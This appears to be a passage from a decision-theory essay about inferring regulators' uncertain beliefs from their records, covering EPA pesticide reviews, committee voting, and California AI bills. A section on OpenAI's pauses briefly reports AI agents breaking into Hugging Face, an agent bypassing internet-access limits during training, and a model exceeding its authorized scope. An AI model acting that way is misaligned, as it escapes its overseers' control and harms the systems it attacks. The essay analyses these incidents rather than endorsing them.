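In 52 per cent of the 245 pesticide decisions, the EPA let the use continue with restrictions, such as a rule that applicators wear protective clothing. Cropper and colleagues counted these decisions as continuations because the agency's documents seldom contained enough data to analyse each restriction. This simplification is reasonable for estimating average weights, but it can produce false bounds on a prior set.

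For the earlier regulator, approving a technology is worth 1 − 100b and refusing it is worth 0, where b is the upper probability of an accident. Suppose the regulator can also approve a restricted version, which gains 0.5 without an accident and loses 19.5 with one, and so is worth 0.5 − 20b. Choosing the restricted version shows that b is between 0.00625 and 0.025. An observer who records the decision only as "approved" would conclude that b is at most 0.01, which is wrong if b is actually 0.02.

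The EPA began 68 special reviews in the period, and 18 ended at a preliminary stage, without a final decision. Ending a review early is also a choice, and anyone who collects only final decisions will miss it.

The data on consequences are also incomplete. Estimates of applicator risk existed for 129 of the 245 uses, and estimates of growers' losses for 167. The agency rarely estimated losses to consumers. It also estimated each pesticide's risk as though nothing would replace it, although growers usually switch to another chemical that may be dangerous as well. Cropper and colleagues nevertheless used the published figures because these were the ones available to the decision-makers. Recovering a prior set likewise requires the outcomes the decision-maker expected, even if those expectations were mistaken.

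A long record can also contain less evidence than its length suggests. One pesticide, captan, accounts for 65 of the 245 decisions and 44 of the 96 cancellations, all from 1989. The agency estimated negligible benefits for all 44 cancelled uses. When B is close to zero, N · r · w ≥ B holds for almost any r, so nearly half of the cancellations provide almost no evidence of how likely the agency thought cancer was. The informative decisions are those in which the agency gave up a large benefit or accepted a substantial risk.

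### A committee that looks like one cautious person

Most institutions decide through several people. Suppose a committee has three members, who give an event probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each has a single prior and utility that is linear in money. The committee may buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs, but only if all three agree.

| Price of the bet | Member with 0.4 | Member with 0.5 | Member with 0.6 | Committee |
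|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | buy | buy | buy | buys |
| 0.45 | sell | buy | buy | abstains |
| 0.55 | sell | sell | buy | abstains |
| 0.65 | sell | sell | sell | sells |

The committee abstains at every price between 0.4 and 0.6. A single maxmin decision-maker whose interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 would do the same, since this is Dow and Werlang's range of prices without trade. Even an observer who saw the committee's decision at every possible price could not tell whether three confident people disagreed or one person was unsure.

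The members' votes would distinguish the two cases. At a price of 0.45, two members want to buy and one wants to sell, whereas three maxmin members with the same interval would all prefer to abstain. Minutes and published dissents can therefore be more informative than a longer list of outcomes.

Changing the starting point can also distinguish a committee that needs unanimity from a maxmin decision-maker. Suppose the committee already owns the bet, and someone offers 0.45 for it. The members with 0.5 and 0.6 refuse, so the committee keeps the bet, although it would not have bought it at that price. The maxmin decision-maker values the bet at 0.4 and sells. For this person, deciding whether to sell at 0.45 is the same problem as deciding whether to buy at 0.45, with 0.45 added to every outcome, which does not change the choice.

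When one member of an institution can block a change, the institution's refusals to act look like caution if the existing policy is safe. The same voting rule would also preserve a dangerous policy, so an observer who sees only cases where the existing policy is safe could easily mistake the rule for a wide prior set.

Other voting rules give other impressions. If the committee trades by majority, it behaves like its middle member, with a single prior of 0.5, and the disagreement disappears from the record. With three states, majority voting can even produce a record that fits no prior set. Suppose each member is certain of a different state, and the acts pay as follows:

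| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A majority of the committee prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, although each member's own preferences are consistent. The committee would pay 0.01 for each of three swaps, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. No maxmin decision-maker would make all three, because each swap requires the new act to be worth at least 0.01 more than the old one, and that cannot be true of all three.

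### Combining maxmin preferences

A group of maxmin members can behave like one maxmin decision-maker in general, not just when trading a single bet, if they agree on how good every outcome is. The group can do this by giving each act the value that its most pessimistic member gives it. As with the hull of observed prices, an act's lowest expected utility over the convex hull of all the members' prior sets occurs somewhere in one member's set. The group therefore follows the maxmin rule with that hull as its prior set. The most pessimistic member may change from act to act, just as the minimizing prior does. When all the members rank two acts the same way, the group ranks them that way too.

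The result does not hold if the members have different interests. Consider two ministers who represent different regions. Both think the probability of drawing a red ball from Ellsberg's urn B is between 0.4 and 0.6. A project will benefit the first minister's region if the ball is red and the second's if it is black. Each minister gives the project a utility of 1 if their own region benefits and 0 otherwise, so each values it at 0.4. Both would prefer an alternative that gives each of them a certain utility of 0.45.

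Suppose the cabinet ranks acts by the maxmin rule, and its utility is the sum of the two ministers' utilities. The project gives a total of 1 whichever ball comes out, and the alternative gives 0.9. The cabinet picks the project whatever its prior set, even though both ministers prefer the alternative.

The cabinet has little choice but to add up its ministers' utilities. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that when the odds are known, a group that maximizes expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences must use a weighted sum of their utilities. Unequal weights don't remove the conflict, because one can rescale the payoffs in the example to match any positive weights. The cabinet can avoid the conflict only by giving one minister no weight. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in 2008 that the difficulty extends to a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, and that it arises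 even when all members have the same prior set.

If a government's record fits the maxmin rule, we cannot conclude that the government has combined its members' cautious preferences. The record might reflect one dominant person, or members who disagree only about the facts. If the record fits no prior set, every member may still follow the maxmin rule.

An institution's membership also changes. Five administrators ran the EPA during the years that Cropper and colleagues studied. One of them, Anne Burford, had a reputation for being unsympathetic to environmentalists. The direct effect of her tenure on cancellations was not statistically significant, but no environmental group commented on the pesticide decisions while she was in office. Comments had large effects, with those from environmental groups making cancellation more likely and those from growers making it less likely.

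Such comments are ambiguous to an observer trying to infer the agency's beliefs. In the pesticide study's model, interest groups may add to the risks and benefits that officials consider, or change how much weight officials put on them. In the terms used here, a comment may change the agency's prior set or its utilities, and either change could have the same effect on the decision.

### News between decisions

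For each pesticide use, the EPA published a proposed decision, invited comments, and then issued a final decision. It proposed to cancel 116 uses and eventually cancelled 96, but at least 70 of the 245 decisions changed between the two stages, in both directions. For example, it proposed to cancel 4 of the 18 uses of the pesticide EDB and then cancelled all 18, while it proposed to cancel all 10 uses of diallate and then cancelled none.

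If the agency's utilities stayed the same, a proposal to cancel implies that the upper probability of harm is at or above some threshold, and a final decision to continue implies that it is at or below the same threshold. The same prior set can explain both decisions only if its upper probability of harm equals the threshold. In a companion paper, Cropper, Evans and colleagues say that if the process works as it should, reversals happen because the comments contain new information or because the agency revises its estimates. An observer then needs to know how a maxmin decision-maker updates its prior set on new information.

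Bayes' rule determines how to update a single prior, but there is more than one reasonable way to apply it to a set of priors. Suppose a technology is either sound or flawed. Approving it has a utility of 1 if sound and −19 if flawed, and refusing has a utility of 0, so approval is a best choice when the upper probability of a flaw is at most 0.05. The regulator first refuses, then orders a trial, and approves after the trial goes well. Everyone agrees that a trial goes well with probability 0.8 if the technology is sound and 0.2 if it is flawed. Under any one prior, a good result therefore divides the odds of a flaw by four.

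Under *prior-by-prior updating*, the regulator applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Approval then shows that the highest updated probability is at most 0.05, so the upper probability before the trial was at most 4/23, or about 0.17. The earlier refusal shows that this pre-trial upper probability was at least 0.05, so the two decisions together confine it to a fairly narrow range.

Under *maximum-likelihood updating*, the regulator keeps only the priors that made the news most likely and applies Bayes' rule to them. A good result was most likely under the prior with the lowest probability of a flaw, so the regulator keeps only that one. Approval now shows that the lower probability before the trial was at most 0.17. The upper probability could have been anything from 0.05 to 1.

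| Before the trial | Prior-by-prior | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Lower probability of a flaw | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Upper probability of a flaw | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 1 |

An observer who doesn't know which rule the regulator used has to keep every prior set that fits under either rule. Here those are all the sets that fit under maximum-likelihood updating, since they include every set that fits under the other rule. Intermediate rules discard a prior only if it made the news much less likely than the best prior did. If the observer assumes nothing about updating, the approval reveals only what the regulator believed after the trial, and the refusal reveals only what the regulator believed before it.

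The observer also has to know whether the decision-maker chose before or after the news arrived. Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An official must plan to bet on red or black, and wins either way if the ball is yellow. Planning to bet on black is better under the maxmin rule, because the probability of "black or yellow" is known to be two thirds, while the probability of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third.

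Now the official learns that the ball is not yellow. With prior-by-prior updating, the probability of red ranges from one third to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to two thirds. The official therefore switches to red, although the aims are the same and the plan allowed for this news. Someone who used maximum-likelihood updating would keep only the prior with no yellow balls and stay with black.

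A maxmin agency could announce what it will do if a test goes well, and then do something else, without being inconsistent or giving in to pressure, though it may appear to have done so. To use such a record, an observer must know whether the announcement bound the agency to its plan. If it did, the later act belongs to the menu of plans the agency faced before the test, and the observer should compare it with the other plans under the original prior set.

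## What a record of AI policy decisions could reveal

California's governor decides alone whether to sign or veto each bill that the Legislature passes, and often explains the decision in writing. (A bill also becomes law if the governor doesn't act in time, which has the same result as signing it.) The governor's decisions on AI therefore fit the theory better than the EPA's decisions on pesticides did, because one person chooses between two known acts. To get numbers from them, an observer still has to supply the stakes, which Governor Gavin Newsom never stated.

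### Newsom's decisions from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it might hold back innovation because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

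A year later he signed Senate Bill 53. Under this law, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, and whistleblowers have legal protection. A new consortium will also plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave three main reasons for signing: the law would help the state respond to incidents, it built on an expert report he had requested after the veto, and it could serve as a blueprint for other governments.

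On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent organizations that assess AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Newsom called for national rules that "match the urgency of this moment".

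The Governor of California signed more AI bills on 30 September, and *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives most prominence to those that protect workers. A governor who believes an AI catastrophe is impossible could still sign a worker protection bill, so such bills add to the record without tightening any bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

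### Bounds under invented stakes

The stakes here are invented to show how the inference works. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L. A bill costs c whether or not the catastrophe happens, and prevents a share r of the loss if it does.

| Act | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0 | −L |
| Sign | −c | −c − (1 − r)L |

Both acts do worse in a catastrophe, so their values depend only on its upper probability, b. Signing is at least as good as a veto when −c − (1 − r)Lb is at least −Lb, which means that

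b ≥ c/(rL).

Let L be 1,000. If SB 1047 would have cost 10 and averted a fifth of the loss, its threshold is 10/200, and the veto implies that b is at most 0.05. If SB 53 costs 1 and averts a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 1/100, and the signature implies that b is at least 0.01. Together they put b between 0.01 and 0.05.

Under these stakes, a governor with the same b throughout would have issued the veto and later signed SB 53, because SB 53 costs less per unit of loss it averts. The two decisions are therefore not a sign of growing concern.

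A governor with a single probability of 0.03 would also have made both decisions, and so would one who thought the probability could be anything from 0 to 0.03. A maxmin governor with upper probability b signs exactly the bills that a governor with the single probability b would sign. So no record of decisions on such bills, however long, could show that a governor has several priors or that the lower probability is above 0.

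The bounds on b depend on L. If the loss is 10,000, the same decisions put b between 0.001 and 0.005. The upper bound is still five times the lower, because L cancels when one threshold is divided by the other. Good estimates of costs and effects would therefore be enough to find this ratio, but to find the bounds themselves, an observer would also need to know how bad the governor thinks a catastrophe would be.

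The formula assumes that the bill limits the damage from a catastrophe. If the bill instead prevents some catastrophes, the observer has to count those as a separate state, as with the town's levee. The formula still holds if every prior in the governor's set gives preventable catastrophes the same share r of the total probability of catastrophe.

### How the stated reasons change the bounds

Most of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 concerned what the bill would achieve, not how likely a catastrophe was. The relevant r is the one he expected, which may have been much lower than the one the bill's supporters expected. If he thought the bill would avert only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.2. If he thought a false sense of security would cancel out all the benefits, r is zero, so a veto is the better act at any probability and sets no upper limit on b.

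Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, complained that the veto message criticized the earlier bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Either flaw would raise the threshold c/(rL), because a bill that is too weak has a lower r and one that is too strict has a higher c. The more of the criticism we accept, the less we can infer about b from the veto.

The veto also left California free to pass a law later. Newsom promised to keep working with the Legislature, and *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces that bill to the working group he convened after the veto. If he already expected to sign something like SB 53 within a year or so, and we ignore the risk in the meantime, a veto was worth −1 − 900b, compared with −10 − 800b for signing SB 1047. The veto then shows only that b is at most 0.09. Wiener later thanked Newsom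 for helping to refine SB 53, so the governor helped write the menu he then chose from.

SB 53 has benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe. In his signing message, the governor emphasizes California's leadership in technology, and a public computing cluster would be useful in any case. If these benefits are worth as much to him as the law costs, he would sign it even with a b of zero.

| What the governor believed, with L = 1,000 | Upper probability b |
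|---|---|
| SB 1047 would avert a fifth of the loss | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| SB 1047 would avert a twentieth of the loss | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| A bill like SB 53 would soon replace SB 1047 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| SB 1047 would avert nothing | 0.01 to 1 |
| SB 53 would pay for itself without a catastrophe | 0 to 0.05 |

Each row after the first changes only one belief. If the governor believed that SB 1047 would avert nothing and that SB 53 would pay for itself, b could be anything from 0 to 1. His stated reasons fit that combination at least as well as they fit the first row.

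The table also depends on his prior set staying the same for a year. The expert report appeared in June 2025, between the two decisions. If it changed his prior set, each decision constrains only the set he had when he made it. Under the stakes in the first row, b could have been 0.001 when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and 0.5 when he signed SB 53 in 2025.

The two laws of September 2026 are harder to use, because they may have cost and achieved very little. If the pair costs 0.1 and averts a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold is 0.005, which adds nothing to what SB 53 showed. If it averts only one two-hundredth, the threshold is 0.02, and the lower limit on b doubles. The less the governor expected from the laws, the more we can infer from his signature about his fear of a catastrophe, provided he signed them for that reason.

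The cost of the bills is also in dispute. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they might lead to a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported them. Support from a leading developer could lower the political cost of signing, and an observer might then mistake a fall in c for a rise in b.

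### The return of the shutdown requirement

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. Two years later, he asked for advice on a very similar idea, a "kill switch" (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes Newsom's order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

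This need not be a change of mind, because a veto rejects a whole bill. (A California governor can strike out individual items only in spending bills.) Suppose the shutdown requirement alone would have cost 2 and averted a tenth of the loss, while the rest of SB 1047 would have cost 8 and averted another tenth. With L at 1,000, the threshold is 0.02 for the shutdown requirement, 0.08 for the rest, and still 0.05 for the whole bill. A governor with a b of 0.03 would veto the bill but sign the shutdown requirement on its own. His interest in a kill switch two years later would then be no evidence that b has changed.

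The governor's beliefs may still have changed. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, cites recent revelations that people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, likewise linked the bill's signing to news from the same week. To measure how much such news changed the governor's beliefs, an observer would need his decisions on similar bills before and after it. A veto of a broad bill and an order to study one of its parts are not similar enough.

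Ordering a study is also weak evidence about b. If the governor wants advice only in order to decide, then some possible finding must be able to persuade him to impose the requirement. If the requirement would cost 2 and the most favourable finding would be that it averts a fifth of the loss, a governor who pays for the study for this reason must have a b of at least 0.01. But a governor who orders a study to reassure voters or postpone a decision might have a b of zero.

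The state published the results on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the recommendations include mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

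Newsom's support for these proposals reveals less than signing a bill would, because they have no legal force yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and that Xavier Becerra is governor-elect. Becerra will therefore probably decide on any resulting bill, and an observer should not add that decision to Newsom's record.

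### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 seem at first to be better evidence than bills, because the company knows its own systems and bears the consequences of delay. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training.

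The company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

To infer a bound from a two-week pause, an observer needs to know which other pauses the company considered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week of pause lowers the company's payoff by 1, an accident would lower it by 1,000, and each week of work on safeguards halves the probability of an accident under every prior in the company's set. If b is the upper probability of an accident before any of this work, a pause of w weeks is worth −w − 1,000b/2ʷ.

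If OpenAI could choose any number of weeks, then choosing two over one shows that b is at least 0.004, and choosing two over three shows that b is at most 0.008. If the only alternative was no pause, the same decision shows that b is at least about 0.003 and sets no upper limit. The public knows that the pause lasted two weeks, but not which of these menus OpenAI had. OpenAI may not have chosen the length in advance, since engineers could have continued the pause until the safeguards passed their tests.

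The assumed effect of the work matters just as much. If each week removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, a free choice of two weeks puts b between 0.011 and 0.012. This range is much narrower than 0.004 to 0.008 and doesn't overlap it. An observer who was wrong about the effect of the safeguards would get a narrow range that doesn't contain the true value of b.

It is also unclear what event b refers to. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. A company that expects lawsuits, or fears losing customers, has reason to pause even if it thinks a catastrophe is impossible. Its pause would then be evidence about the upper probability of another break-in, a risk that the summer's events had already given people enough reason to take seriously.

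The shelved release cannot be paired with an earlier release as the governor's veto can be paired with his signature. OpenAI had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September. Suppose the company will release a model only if the upper probability of an accident is at most some threshold t. The release shows that this probability was at most t for GPT-6 Astra, and the shelving shows that it was at least t for GPT-6.1 Astra. These are different probabilities, so each is bounded on only one side. The company also had evidence from tests on the newer model that outsiders lacked when they tried to interpret its decision.

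Finally, a governor's decision on a bill is public either way, but a company rarely announces that it considered a pause and carried on. Those unannounced decisions would set upper limits on b, so an observer who collects only announced pauses will have plenty of evidence that the company was worried but almost no evidence of how worried it could have been.

### Credences inferred from interest rates

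Financial markets record far more choices than any governor or company does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, use long-term interest rates to infer what investors believe about AI. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information.)

Chow and his co-authors argue that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer later or to kill them. Either belief should push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. But rates on loans of 30 years or more were low when they wrote. They conclude that either investors did not expect such powerful AI in the next few decades, or the market was badly wrong and people could profit by betting on higher rates.

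The argument assumes a standard model of saving and traders with enough money to correct the price. Somebody who expects extinction may have little reason to bet on it, because the bet makes a profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Fear of extinction could therefore be fairly common among traders and hardly affect rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in rates instead of their level. It finds that long-term US bond yields fell around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or gave less probability to extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, or both. It would be odd for better AI models to make dramatic change seem less likely, though the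 releases might have ruled out some even more dramatic possibilities.

Neither of these works assumes the maxmin rule, and the conclusions change if savers follow it. A maxmin saver who would rather be alive uses the prior with the highest probability of extinction, so a low interest rate is evidence that even this upper probability is low. But for an economic boom, the worst prior is the one with the lowest probability, so a low rate shows only that the lower probability of a boom is small. The saver might put the probability of a boom anywhere from 0 to 0.9 and still save as though it will never happen.

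Even for extinction, the limit is loose. Suppose the real interest rate is 2 per cent a year, and the saver is perfectly patient and expects to consume the same amount every year. The whole 2 per cent is then compensation for the risk of dying before spending the money, and the upper probability of extinction is about 2 per cent a year, or 45 per cent over 30 years. If impatience accounts for 1 percentage point of the rate, the 30-year figure falls to 26 per cent. If impatience and expected growth account for all of it, the figure is zero. An observer therefore has to estimate impatience and expected growth to within a fraction of a percentage point to learn much about AI from the remainder.

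### A bet on the end of the world

In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet with Yudkowsky, a writer who considers AI extremely dangerous, on whether AI will end the world by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by then.

If Yudkowsky valued money equally in both years and could not borrow elsewhere, accepting the bet showed that he gave the end of the world a probability of at least one half. Otherwise, his chance of paying out the $200 would have been above one half, and he would have expected to lose money. By the same reasoning, Caplan put the probability of the end of the world at one half or less.

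The bet is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5 per cent above inflation. Someone with expensive credit card debt would do well to accept it even if they were sure the world would survive. Any other loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. An observer can infer a belief about AI from the terms only if they know how else the borrower could have raised money.

Yudkowsky's bet bears on his upper probability of a catastrophe, not his lower one. The bet pays off in a catastrophe, but he would still be far worse off than if he lost, just as the town that bought pumps would still be worse off if it flooded.

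### Evidence that would narrow the bounds

Estimates of cost and effect would help most with the California record, especially if they came from the governor's own advisers before he decided. Public documents supply only a small part of this. The committee's analysis of SB 53 marks the bill as having fiscal effects, but Newsom's concern in 2024 was lost innovation, which is much harder to estimate than state spending.

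Independent audits could provide some evidence about effects by showing how often safeguards fail. But according to CalMatters, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Under one proposal in the November recommendations, state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own.

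More decisions would narrow the existing range if their thresholds fell inside it. With L at 1,000, a bill that costs 5 and averts a fifth of the loss has a threshold of 0.025, so a governor's decision on it would rule out the part of the 0.01 to 0.05 range on one side of 0.025. If the Legislature turned the November recommendations into ten separate bills instead of one large bill, the next governor's decisions could provide ten such thresholds rather than one.

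Choices of amount are more informative than choices between yes and no. Suppose a governor can spend any amount x on safety, and this averts a share x/(x + 10) of a loss of 1,000. At the best amount, one more unit of spending averts exactly one unit of expected loss under the minimizing prior, which gives

b = (x + 10)²/10,000.

Spending 5 then shows that b is 0.0225, and spending 10 shows that it is 0.04. Spending nothing shows only that b is at most 0.01. The exact values depend on the whole relationship between spending and safety, including at amounts that nobody has tried.

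Several of the November recommendations involve choices of this kind. One would cut the deadline for companies to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. An observer learns more when a legislature picks 48 hours over both 24 and 72 than when it only decides to require reports. Faster reports would also help establish what a developer knew when it decided to pause or continue. Another recommendation would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a choice that is now hidden from the public.

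A stated threshold would remove the need to estimate L, c and r separately. If the law required officials to order a shutdown whenever the probability of a catastrophe over the next month exceeded 1 in 1,000, each decision would show whether their probability was above or below that figure. If officials had a range of probabilities, the law would have to specify which one to compare with the threshold. The maxmin rule uses the highest, but a court might reasonably expect a best estimate.

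Observers could also ask decision-makers what they believe. A range would be more useful than a single number, since a cautious person asked for one number might give either the worst case or the middle of their range. The students in the experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues stated ranges broadly similar to those inferred from their choices, but unlike politicians and executives, they had no voters or shareholders to persuade. A public statement is probably most useful as a check on the other assumptions. If Newsom said that he had never put the risk above 0.001, signing SB 53 would be inconsistent with the stakes in the first row of the table, and an observer would have to change the stakes or give up the maxmin rule.

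None of this reveals anything about the lower probability. For that, the decision-maker would have to survive a catastrophe and be better off than without one, as the over-insured town would be. An investor could bet heavily enough against AI companies to profit from a serious but limited disaster.

Politics could provide another example. CalMatters reports that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he has contrasted his approach with Donald Trump's. Imagine an official who cares only about winning the next election and loses 1 unit of support by signing a safety bill. Suppose first that voters blame inaction after a disaster, so an official who didn't sign loses 30. The official signs when 30b is at least 1, where b is the upper probability of disaster, so signing implies that b is at least one thirtieth. Suppose instead that voters reward those who gave warning, so an official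 who signed gains 30 in a disaster. The official then signs when 30a is at least 1, where a is the lower probability, so signing implies that every prior in the official's set gives disaster a probability of at least one thirtieth.
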